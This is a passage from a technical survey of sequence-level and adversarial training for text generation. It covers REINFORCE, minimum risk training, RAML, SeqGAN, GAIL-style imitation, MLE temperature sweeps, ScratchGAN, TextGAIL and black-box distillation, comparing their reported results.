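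Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. To use it, a developer samples an output, computes its score and multiplies the gradient of the output's log-probability by that score. The score does not have to be differentiable, so it can come from a metric such as BLEU. Because the log-probability is a sum over tokens, the result is the ordinary MLE update with the sampled text as the label, scaled by the score. Every token gets the same weight, including good tokens in a bad text.

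Subtracting a baseline b from the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged if b does not depend on the sampled output, because

E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

However, individual updates can change a lot. Suppose past samples have scored 0.4 on average and the model now draws three different translations of a sentence.

| Sampled translation | Score | Weight without baseline | Weight with baseline 0.4 |
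|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |

If a model has a separate logit (an unnormalised log-probability) for each possible translation, the update without the baseline raises the logit of even the poor translation C. It also lowers the logit of every translation that the model did not draw, including any that are better than A. With the baseline, the update raises the logit of A, lowers those of B and C, and leaves the others unchanged because the weights sum to zero. The two rules agree over infinitely many samples, but training usually draws only a few per sentence.

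### MIXER and minimum risk training

REINFORCE needs a reasonable starting model. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, a randomly initialised model almost never writes anything that earns a score, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge. Their method, MIXER, first trains the model with MLE. It then keeps the MLE loss for all but the last two or three tokens of each text, which the model generates itself and is trained on with REINFORCE. The generated part grows in stages until it covers the whole text. The REINFORCE baseline is a linear regression on the network's internal state.

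The team tested MIXER on headline writing, German-to-English translation and image captioning. ROUGE-2, the score for headlines, is the share of the reference's word pairs that the output contains.

| Task | MLE | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

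In translation, scheduled sampling achieved most of the improvement without any sequence score. In headline generation, the results depended heavily on the choice of metric. MIXER reached a BLEU score of 9.32 when trained on BLEU but only 5.80 when trained on ROUGE-2, below the 8.16 of MLE. Two metrics that both count matching word sequences can therefore move in opposite directions, so a higher score on the training metric is weak evidence of better headlines.

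Minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) brought to neural translation in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, minimises the expected loss

R = Σ over pairs (x, y*) of E over y from π of [ Δ(y, y*) ],

where y* is the reference and Δ is usually the negative BLEU score. This is the expected score again with its sign reversed, but the method estimates it differently. For each source sentence, the algorithm collects a set S of up to about 100 sampled translations plus the reference, and rescales their probabilities within the set:

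Q(y) = π(y | x)^α / Σ over y′ in S of π(y′ | x)^α.

With r = −Δ and r̄ for the average score under Q, the gradient of the expected score is

α Σ over y in S of Q(y) [ r(y) − r̄ ] ∇log π(y | x).

Each candidate competes with the others for the same sentence, so the method has a baseline built in.

Minimum risk training raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points on Chinese–English test sets, but by only 1.4 on English–French and 1.6 on English–German. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese–English gains were larger because that data has four references per sentence and because Chinese and English differ more, which left more room for improvement. Two people compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced each one, and preferred minimum risk training in about 54% of cases and MLE in about 23%.

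Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that, because of the rescaling, the sampled version does not in general maximise the expected score. In their counterexample, the model's single parameter should settle at 0.25 but settles at about 0.295. The expected score is then 0.560 instead of 0.5625, so this example shows a flaw in the theory more than a practical danger.

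### The best output and the right distribution

None of these objectives trains the model to match a distribution. The expected score averages the scores of individual outputs, weighted by π, so it is highest when the model gives all its probability to the top-scoring output. Shen and colleagues illustrate their method with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.5 and −0.3. As the best candidate's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the risk falls from −0.50 to −0.83. Their example ends there, but the risk would keep falling to −1.0, which it reaches when the model always produces the best candidate.

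Suppose that human translators render a sentence one way 60% of the time and another way 40%, and that an output scores 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. A model that reproduces the human proportions scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average, while one that always picks the more common version averages 0.6. Maximising the score therefore means never producing the second version, even though human translators also use it.

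For translation this may be acceptable, since a reader usually needs only one good version. It suits stories and conversation much less, where a new text also has no reference to be compared with. This is one reason later work turned to learned discriminators. A fixed metric may also give its highest scores to poor text. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) uses minimum risk training to examine metrics for this problem, since training a model to maximize a metric shows which texts the metric scores highly.

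Reward-augmented maximum likelihood turns the score into a distribution. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, define the target

q(y | y*) = exp( r(y, y*) / τ ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and the temperature τ sets how far they spread. For Shen and colleagues' three candidates, τ = 0.5 gives probabilities of 62%, 23% and 15%. With τ = 0.1, the best candidate gets 99%.

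Reinforcement learning with a bonus of τ times the model's entropy minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖q), so its optimum is the same target q. Norouzi and colleagues instead minimise the forward KL, KL(q‖π). In practice, they draw an altered copy of each reference from q and train on it with the ordinary MLE loss. Because q stays fixed during training, the method needs neither rollouts nor a pretrained model. The RLHF target given earlier has the same exponential form, but multiplies the exponential by a reference model's probabilities.

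Norouzi and colleagues used the negative of the number of edits between an output and its reference as the reward, instead of BLEU, which makes altered copies easy to generate. In a speech task that involved identifying the sequence of sounds, the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.9% at the best temperature, τ = 0.9. At that setting, the model was rarely trained on an intact reference, and sequences of 20 sounds commonly had five to nine edits. Gains in English–French translation were much smaller, with average BLEU rising from 36.50 to 36.91.

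This target is a proper distribution, but it differs from the distribution of human text. It surrounds each reference with random errors, which disappear only as τ approaches zero and the method reduces to MLE. A model that matched q perfectly would make the same random errors when sampled. The experiments largely avoid this problem because they search for the most likely output instead of sampling. Their gains are therefore evidence that noise in the targets helps a model find one good answer, but little evidence about whether it can produce a realistic variety of answers.

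### Hallucinated translations

Most of this work judged success by overlap with references. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, looked directly at faithfulness to the source. They trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on legal and IT texts, subtitles and the Koran. Human annotators counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to its source. One MLE model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", which sounds like its medical training data.

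| Training | Hallucinations outside the training domain | BLEU outside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| MLE | 35% | 9.7 |
| MLE, then minimum risk | 29% | 10.2 |
| MLE with label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 |
| MLE with label smoothing, then minimum risk | 26% | 12.0 |

Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true token to all the others. It raised BLEU by more than minimum risk training did but barely reduced hallucinations, so BLEU does not track faithfulness closely. On medical text, models trained with MLE hallucinated in only 1% to 2% of cases, and minimum risk training did not consistently improve BLEU.

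Wang and Sennrich attribute part of the problem to exposure bias. They measured the probability that the models assigned to correct translations and to random sentences from the medical data. After the first few tokens, the MLE model assigned about the same probability to both, so once it had started on an unrelated sentence, its predictions would do little to bring it back to the source. With minimum risk training, the model assigned higher probability to the correct translations than to the random sentences.

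This is good evidence that training on a sequence score can improve faithfulness, although more than a quarter of the translations were still hallucinations. It is weaker evidence that exposure bias caused the hallucinations, because minimum risk training both changes the training prefixes and penalizes output that does not resemble the reference, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

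### Reward or sharpening

The most serious criticism of this line of work is that the reward may not cause the gains. Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English translation model using REINFORCE with a reward based on BLEU, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the model reached 30.72.

A constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, but it still affects individual updates. If a token has probability 0.9, the algorithm samples it nine times in ten and raises its logit by 0.1 times the step size. One time in ten, it samples another token and lowers the logit by 0.9 times the step size. These changes average to zero, but most updates make the likely token more likely. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their experiment with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from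 3.45 to 2.82. A sharper distribution makes the output less diverse, and it can raise BLEU without the model learning anything new about translation.

Choshen and colleagues also simulated REINFORCE on realistic next-token distributions. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most likely only if it had started as the second most likely. When their translation model did not already rank the correct token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. They conclude that REINFORCE mainly helps a model that is already nearly right.

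Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that the model in this test had little to learn from the reward because it had already trained on the same kind of text. They took a model trained on a general translation corpus and adapted it to TED talks.

| Adaptation method | BLEU on the talks |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
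| REINFORCE, constant reward | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward with baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| MLE on the reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution about as much as minimum risk training did but brought no improvement, so sharpening cannot explain the gains here. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer instead trained further on the kind of text that the model already knew, the largest gain was about 0.5 points. Both studies found that rewards add little in that situation, but the constant reward helped in Choshen and colleagues' experiments and not in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. MLE on the references beat every reward-based method, which is unsurprising because a full translation carries much more information than a single score. Rewards are therefore most useful when someone can judge outputs but cannot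 supply good ones.

Wang and Sennrich did not test a constant reward, so sharpening could have contributed to their result. Their comparison with random sentences is evidence against sharpening as the main cause, because sharpening alone would not obviously favour correct translations over random sentences that had been equally likely under the model.

Gains in BLEU also did not always show up in human evaluation. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes one such case and adds that reinforcement learning had difficulty improving on stronger baselines.

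RLHF also scores whole outputs, but with a learned reward model instead of BLEU. RLVR went back to a fixed rule, and it works best with pretrained models that already answer some questions correctly. Choshen and colleagues expected this kind of training to succeed under a similar condition.

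## Adversarial text generation compared with maximum likelihood

Adversarial training needs no reference for each output because it replaces the fixed score with a discriminator. This is a classifier that estimates the probability D(x) that a text x came from the corpus rather than the model. D(x) is the reward for training the model, called the generator. Developers repeatedly retrain the discriminator on the generator's latest output, so text that earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in the discriminator becomes a negative example in the next round.

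Between 2016 and 2019, researchers published many adversarial text generation systems and usually reported better text than MLE produced. Most of these gains disappeared once other researchers compared the systems with MLE at several levels of diversity.

### From a classifier to a divergence

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the idea in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), usually shortened to GANs. The two networks play a game with the objective

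min over π, max over D of: E over x from p of [ log D(x) ] + E over x from π of [ log(1 − D(x)) ].

For a fixed generator, each text x contributes p(x) log D(x) + π(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the optimal discriminator,

D*(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + π(x) ).

In the earlier example, the corpus contains only AA and BB, and the generator draws each token independently with equal probability. AA has probability 0.5 in the data and 0.25 under the generator, so D*(AA) = 2/3. AB never occurs in the data, so D*(AB) = 0.

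With the optimal discriminator D*, the objective equals 2 · JS(p, π) − log 4, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its minimum is −log 4, which the generator reaches only when π = p. D* is then 1/2 for every text, so the discriminator can do no better than guess.

The optimal discriminator gives D*/(1 − D*) = p/π, so a classifier can estimate this ratio from samples alone, although nobody can compute p(x) for real language.

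Two conditions behind this result fail in practice. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof of convergence lets both players change their functions freely, whereas real training adjusts the weights of neural networks. The result also requires an optimal discriminator. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) shows that without one, the generator minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Lowering this bound does not guarantee that the divergence falls.

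### One iteration of SeqGAN

An image generator outputs continuous pixel values. The discriminator's gradient indicates whether each pixel should be slightly brighter or darker, and backpropagation carries this information into the generator's weights. A text generator outputs probabilities and then samples a token. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the sampled token unchanged and occasionally replaces it with another, so the sampled token has no useful derivative. A token also cannot be made slightly more realistic, because the vocabulary contains nothing in between two tokens.

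One way round this is to give the discriminator a weighted blend of tokens, which makes the output differentiable but biases the gradient. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, use REINFORCE instead, which is unbiased but noisy. They first train the generator with MLE and the discriminator on the generator's samples. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The generator writes a text of T tokens.
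2. For every position t before the last, the algorithm keeps the first t tokens and samples N completions from a copy of the generator. The average of D over these completions becomes the value of token t. The value of the last token is D for the text itself.
3. REINFORCE updates the generator, weighting the log-probability gradient of each token by that token's value.
4. The generator writes a fresh set of negative examples, as many as there are real ones, and the discriminator trains on both sets.

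Suppose the generator produces "The dog barked purple". Completions of "The dog barked" might score 0.6 on average, while the finished sentence scores 0.1. The token "barked" then gets a weight of 0.6 and "purple" gets 0.1. With a single score for the sentence, all four words would get 0.1. But to compute separate weights for a text of 20 tokens, with ten completions per position, the algorithm has to sample 1,900 additional tokens.

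Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN on artificial data. A randomly initialised LSTM, the oracle, generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens. Each model's score was the average negative log-probability of its sequences under the oracle, so lower was better. MLE scored 9.04, scheduled sampling 8.99, REINFORCE with a BLEU reward 8.95 and SeqGAN 8.74. In a second test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether poems were written by humans. They said yes for 54% of SeqGAN's poems, 42% of MLE's and 60% of the real ones.

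Training was sensitive to the balance between the generator and the discriminator. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading.

Later systems kept the general design but changed the reward signal. RankGAN ranked each text against others instead of classifying it as real or generated, and LeakGAN passed the discriminator's internal features to the generator during generation.

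### The choice of reward and mode collapse

GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) attributes this to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which it describes as behaving like the reverse KL. In the AA/BB example, however, the Jensen–Shannon divergence did not favour either the covering model or the collapsed one.

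SeqGAN's reward has a tilt of its own. The expected REINFORCE update is Σₓ r(x) ∇π(x). With an optimal discriminator and r = D*, this becomes

Σₓ [ p(x) / (p(x) + π(x)) ] ∇π(x) = ∇ Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) + π(x) ) = −∇ KL(p‖m), with m = (p + π)/2.

The generator is therefore trained to minimize only one of the two halves of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Other functions of the same discriminator give other divergences, and the table lists their values for the two models.

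| Reward for a text | Divergence that training lowers | Covers both texts (q = 0.5) | Always writes AA (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/(1 − D) | Forward KL | 0.693 | infinite |
| −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| D, as in SeqGAN | KL(p‖m) | 0.288 | 0.144 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Reverse KL | infinite | 0.693 |

The first row is ordinary MLE, written as REINFORCE with reward p/π. With D as the reward, the collapsed model scores twice as high as the one that covers the data. This calculation assumes an optimal discriminator and a generator that cannot fit the data, so it does not prove that SeqGAN collapses for this reason. But it means a developer can change the preference for diversity without changing the discriminator.

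Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, show that adversarial training can target a whole family of divergences. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(p‖π) = Σₓ π(x) f( p(x)/π(x) ),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The function f*(t) = sup over u of [ ut − f(u) ] is the conjugate of f. By its definition, f(u) ≥ ut − f*(t) for every u and t. Substituting u = p(x)/π(x) and t = T(x), multiplying by π(x) and summing gives

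D_f(p‖π) ≥ E over x from p of [ T(x) ] − E over x from π of [ f*(T(x)) ].

The right-hand side can be estimated from samples alone. Training a network T to maximise it tightens the bound, which becomes exact at T(x) = f′(p(x)/π(x)). With f(u) = u log u, the divergence is the forward KL and f*(t) = exp(t − 1). Another choice of f gives the original GAN objective. Adversarial training is thus a way to estimate a divergence, and the choice of f determines which one.

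### Adversarial imitation and maximum-entropy IRL

In the same year as SeqGAN, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the adversarial game to imitation in control tasks, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL. Their discriminator classifies state–action pairs, so the game compares occupancy measures. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the resulting objective as

min over π of JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π),

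where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert, H is the policy's entropy and λ sets the weight of the entropy bonus.

With finite demonstrations, exact matching would rule out everything missing from the sample, as the reverse KL does. Ho and Ermon's neural classifier gives similar scores to similar state-action pairs, so a pair the expert never produced need not get a low score. In text, the state is a prefix and the action is the next token, so each pair is just a longer prefix. GAIL for language therefore in effect uses a discriminator that scores every prefix of a text, while SeqGAN's discriminator scores only finished texts.

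*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that GAIL does not recover a reward function, despite its connection with inverse reinforcement learning. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and no longer scores any behaviour higher than another.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a formulation that keeps its reward. They model the corpus as a sample from

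p_φ(x) = exp( R_φ(x) ) / Z, with R_φ(x) = Σₜ r_φ(sₜ, aₜ),

where φ stands for the parameters of a reward network that scores each token. Training alternates between two steps. The reward step maximises the likelihood of the real texts under p_φ, and its gradient is

E over real texts of [ ∇R_φ ] − E over texts from p_φ of [ ∇R_φ ].

This raises the reward of real texts and lowers the reward of texts that the reward network currently overrates. Sampling from p_φ is difficult, so Shi and colleagues sample from the generator and give each text a weight proportional to exp(R_φ)/π. The generator step then maximises

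E over x from π of [ R_φ(x) ] + H(π) = log Z − KL(π‖p_φ).

Because of the entropy term H(π), the best policy is p_φ itself rather than one that generates only the highest-reward text. If both steps succeed, p_φ equals p and the reward is log p(x) plus a constant.

That reward measures how common a text is. The fit is not evidence that writers were pursuing it, because any distribution that gives every text some probability can be written as exp(R)/Z. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish IRL from imitation learning by IRL's assumption that people's choices maximise an expected reward. By this standard, Shi and colleagues' method is closer to imitation, because its assumption about whole texts holds for almost any distribution.

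### How one good sentence can win

The outputs had no individual references, so Yu and colleagues used the whole test set as the reference for BLEU. The score then measures how many of a text's short word sequences, up to five words long for BLEU-5, appear somewhere in real text. A generator can therefore get a perfect score by repeating one real sentence.

Self-BLEU detects this failure. It applies BLEU to each generated text with the other generated texts as references, so a high score means the samples resemble one another. The repeated sentence gets the maximum score, which is the worst possible. Shi and colleagues address the same problem with backward BLEU, which scores real texts against the generated ones. A generator that misses much of the variety in real text gets a low score.

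Shi and colleagues trained several models on image captions and asked 20 people to judge whether each of 20 captions per system was real.

| Source of captions | BLEU-4 | Backward BLEU-4 | Share judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.498 | 0.551 | 0.205 |
| SeqGAN | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.450 |
| LeakGAN | 0.699 | 0.549 | 0.543 |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.586 | 0.660 | 0.550 |
| Real captions | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.725 |

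LeakGAN's BLEU is well above that of real captions, probably because it relies on common phrases. The maximum-entropy method looks best overall, with scores close to those of real text on both measures. However, Shi and colleagues reported the MLE model at only one setting, and people accepted only a small share of its captions, which suggests that the setting was a poor one for that model.

The artificial-data test has a similar blind spot. Writing o for the oracle's distribution, its score is

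−E over x from π of [ log o(x) ] = KL(π‖o) + H(π).

A model can improve its score by matching the oracle more closely or by generating less diverse text. A model that always generates the oracle's most likely sequence gets the best (lowest) possible score.

### The temperature sweep

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) bases its comparison on the sampling temperature α. Sampling at temperature α raises each next-token probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results to sum to one. At α = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. Low temperatures make text more predictable and repetitive. Adjusting the temperature requires no further training.

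If a GAN scores better than MLE on quality but worse on diversity, it may be a better model, or MLE may be able to match it by sampling at a lower temperature. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. If one model has higher quality at every level of diversity, it is the better choice whatever balance the user wants.

They also gave the GANs a generous chance to perform well. Most official implementations collapsed so badly that published results were hard to reproduce, so they built their own system, RL-GAN. It combined options from several papers, including MLE pretraining, LeakGAN's shared features, rewards at every step, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus and alternation between adversarial and MLE updates. They ran 300 trials per dataset to find the best configuration. The MLE model used the same code with adversarial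 training switched off and got one-sixth as many trials.

On the artificial data, they compared published scores with their own MLE model at several temperatures.

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL (Shi and colleagues) | 6.91 |
| MLE, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| MLE, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| MLE, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

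MLE has the worst score in the table at temperature 1.0 but beats every adversarial model at 0.4. Small gaps between scores mean little, because the figures come from different papers and Yu and colleagues' own MLE model scored 9.04. Shi and colleagues report a score of 5.75 for the training data itself, and a measure of realism is flawed if a model can beat the real data on it. At temperature 0.001, the MLE model writes practically the same sequence every time.

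The conclusion that MLE is the better model comes from the full sweep, not from the low scores alone. The sweep also measures diversity, using the model's loss on held-out sequences. MLE did better than SeqGAN, LeakGAN and RL-GAN throughout the range. It only tied with cooperative training, which avoids reinforcement learning and has an objective similar to MLE's, but is much more complicated.

The second test used sentences from news articles.

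| Source of sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| MLE, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

MLE at temperature 0.8 beats LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's sentences are more varied than MLE's at this setting but match real text far less often, so comparing the two requires MLE's results at other temperatures. Caccia and colleagues found that MLE outperformed all the reinforcement-learning GANs across temperatures. On image captions, MLE and LeakGAN both had a BLEU-5 of 0.21, but MLE's Self-BLEU-5 was 0.38 and LeakGAN's was 0.51. MLE did much better here than in Shi and colleagues' experiment on similar data.

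BLEU is a poor measure of whether text makes sense, so the team added two metrics based on language models. One scores generated text with a model trained on real text, which rewards quality. The other trains a model on generated text and tests it on real text, which penalizes both poor quality and lack of variety. Adding these metrics did not change the ranking.

Other findings suggest why the GANs did so badly. As soon as adversarial training began, the generator's entropy dropped sharply and its loss on held-out text jumped. The best RL-GAN configurations had long MLE pretraining and the smallest learning rates, which kept them close to the pretrained model. The entropy drop resembles a result from Choshen and colleagues' translation experiments, in which even a constant reward made the model's output distribution more peaked. Caccia and colleagues did not run a constant-reward control,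 so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the discriminator's scores.

### ScratchGAN

GANs might do better without MLE pretraining if it ties them to the MLE solution. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a generator with no MLE stage. Their model, ScratchGAN, is the one He and colleagues later used in their test of exposure bias.

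Early in training, a discriminator for whole sentences would reject every output, much as Ranzato and colleagues' untrained models almost never earned a score. ScratchGAN instead uses a recurrent discriminator that scores the text after every token, much as GAIL would. The reward at step t is 2D − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, and REINFORCE weights each token by the discounted sum of the rewards from that point on. Scoring every token also removes the need for SeqGAN's compute-heavy completions of partial sentences.

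Larger batches of 512 or 768 sentences helped most, because they made the REINFORCE gradient less noisy. Regularising the discriminator also helped a lot by preventing it from memorising the training sentences. The final system added pretrained word embeddings and a moving-average baseline. It also gave the discriminator explicit information about each token's position. Without this information, the generator avoided short and long sentences.

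Training was stable. None of the 50 runs on the news data, each with a different random seed, diverged or collapsed. The best discount factor on this dataset was 0.23, so a reward two tokens ahead counted for about 5% of an immediate one. With that setting, the generator learned mostly from the discriminator's scores for the current token and those close to it. A wide range of discount factors worked reasonably well, so the low best value doesn't prove that rewards from further ahead were useless.

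The comparison with MLE depends on the measure. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues relied mainly on the Fréchet embedding distance, which converts sentences into vectors, fits one Gaussian to the real vectors and another to the generated ones, and measures the distance between the two. ScratchGAN did slightly better than MLE on this measure, including when the researchers varied the temperature. MLE's samples were more diverse, judging by the language-model scores.

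On real news text, ScratchGAN had a perplexity of 154, compared with 42 for MLE, a difference of 1.3 nats per word or 26 nats over a 20-word sentence. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues object that perplexity favours MLE because MLE training minimises it. Their embedding distance favours ScratchGAN, because they used it to select the best ScratchGAN model but selected the MLE model by perplexity.

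"Training Language GANs from Scratch" describes ScratchGAN and MLE as comparable, with ScratchGAN giving up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency. Caccia and colleagues cite the same experiments as further support for MLE. ScratchGAN's samples are not strong evidence in its favor. One begins "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game". However, its sentences shared fewer long word sequences with the training data than MLE's did, so copying does not explain its scores.

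De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also show that a model can score well on both BLEU and Self-BLEU and still write incoherent sentences. They trained a 5-gram model, which chooses each word based only on the previous four. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 20.67 on BLEU-5 and 19.73 on Self-BLEU-5, close to the 20.73 that real training data scored on both. Yet one of its sentences starts "The bridge opens fire Dallas".

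### How far the result extends

These experiments used small recurrent networks. The news dataset has about 300,000 sentences, a vocabulary of 5,700 words and a maximum length of 50 tokens. The MLE models and discriminators were far weaker than later pretrained transformers. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) also concluded that adversarial learning hurt performance and that GANs were often unstable, but it covered the same generation of systems.

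Most of the tests were also unconditional, meaning that the model wrote sentences without a prompt or source. Such tests measure fidelity to the data but not faithfulness to a source. A discriminator might be more useful when it can check whether an output fits a particular input.

Temperature is only one way to trade diversity for quality. It sharpens each next-token distribution separately, which is different from sharpening the distribution over whole sentences. Caccia and colleagues found that stochastic beam search and rejecting the generator's less likely samples gave slightly better trade-offs than temperature but took much more computation. MLE still beat RL-GAN with these methods, so the ranking does not seem to be specific to temperature.

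The evidence on exposure bias is weaker. Caccia and colleagues argue that MLE should do worst on long text, so its success there means exposure bias is a smaller problem than unstable GAN training. But their "long" texts were single news sentences, far shorter than the texts in which Arora and colleagues found substantial accumulated error.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, report an advantage for GANs that the earlier tests could have missed. They had models complete real news sentences from prefixes of different lengths. MLE had the higher BLEU after short prefixes, but its score fell faster as the prefixes grew longer, and the GANs overtook it on sentences from outside the training set. Xu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to unfamiliar prefixes. They tested completion only at temperature 0.5 and scored it only for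 quality, so a temperature sweep might change the result. A model that depends less on its prefix would also lose less quality when the prefix is unfamiliar, and BLEU against a whole corpus does not measure whether a completion fits its prefix.

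## Adversarial imitation starting from pretrained models

Most of the GANs that performed worse than MLE were trained almost entirely on one small dataset. Their discriminators could detect unusual word sequences but had little basis for judging whether a sentence made sense. Since 2020, researchers have initialized both networks from pretrained language models. A pretrained discriminator can use knowledge that is missing from the training set, and a pretrained generator writes well enough for some of its samples to earn higher rewards than others. Pretraining also makes the MLE baseline much stronger, so adversarial training now has to improve on text that is already fluent.

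### TextGAIL

Pretraining alone did not rescue the older methods. When Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, put pretrained networks into SeqGAN, training diverged. Their own system uses GPT-2 with 117 million parameters as the generator and RoBERTa, a pretrained model of similar size often used for classification, as the discriminator. After a short MLE stage, it differs from SeqGAN in three ways:

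- The discriminator compares a real and a generated text for the same prompt. If it gives them the scores s_r and s_g, the generator's reward is σ(s_g − s_r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, limits each update. It divides a text's new probability by its old one and gives no credit for moving this ratio outside a narrow band around 1.
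- Human-written texts make up 30% of the generator's batches at the start and a falling share later. They earn a constant reward, which amounts to mixing in some MLE.

Wu and colleagues tested these parts on the task of writing a sentence that contains three given words. The full system reached a perplexity of 14.9, compared with 111 without PPO and 133 without the human-written texts. BLEU-2 fell from 16.2 to 13.7 when an ordinary real-or-generated classifier replaced the comparison, and to 15.1 when the discriminator started from random weights.

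The team compared TextGAIL with an MLE-fine-tuned GPT-2 baseline over a range of temperatures, as Caccia and colleagues had recommended. TextGAIL had the better trade-off between quality and diversity on image captions and on two tasks with prompts, but was not significantly better on news sentences. Human evaluators compared samples at a single decoding setting.

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred MLE |
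|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Sentence from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Ending for a short story | 60.5% | 23.4% |

Only the differences on the last two tasks are statistically significant. This fits the idea that a discriminator is most useful when it can check whether an output suits its input. The earlier tests could not show this because they were unconditional.

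The discriminator also learned something about meaning. Without being trained for the task, it picked the more sensible of two story endings 79.1% of the time. A discriminator without pretraining scored 51.2%, close to chance, so most of this ability depends on pretraining. GPT-2 trained with MLE scored 69.6%, but its architecture differs from that of the RoBERTa discriminator, so the gap may not be due to adversarial training.

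### Distillation with and without the teacher's probabilities

Many later systems imitate a stronger language model, called the teacher, instead of human writers. If a developer can read the teacher's token probabilities, this needs no discriminator. The smaller model, or student, writes a response y, and both models score each token:

KL(π‖p) = E over y from π of Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ],

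where p is now the teacher. Unlike a corpus, a teacher model gives some probability to almost any sentence, so the reverse KL is practical here. This approach is called on-policy distillation, and its best-known versions are MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, and GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, both published in 2024. It requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in its simplest form, a tokenizer that both models share.

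Companies often provide only the text of their models' answers. The usual method is then SFT on those answers, which *SODA* (2026) calls the dominant approach to this "black-box" distillation. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, proposed generative adversarial distillation (GAD) as an alternative. They collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 chat prompts and trained a discriminator D to minimise

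−log σ( D(teacher's response) − D(student's response) ).

This is TextGAIL's pairwise loss in different notation. It is also the Bradley–Terry loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model to human preferences, except that the teacher's response always counts as the preferred one.

The student's reward is the raw score D. Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward as a baseline, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

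The optimal discriminator shows how GAD relates to on-policy distillation. Given two responses a and b, one from each model, the probability that a is the teacher's is

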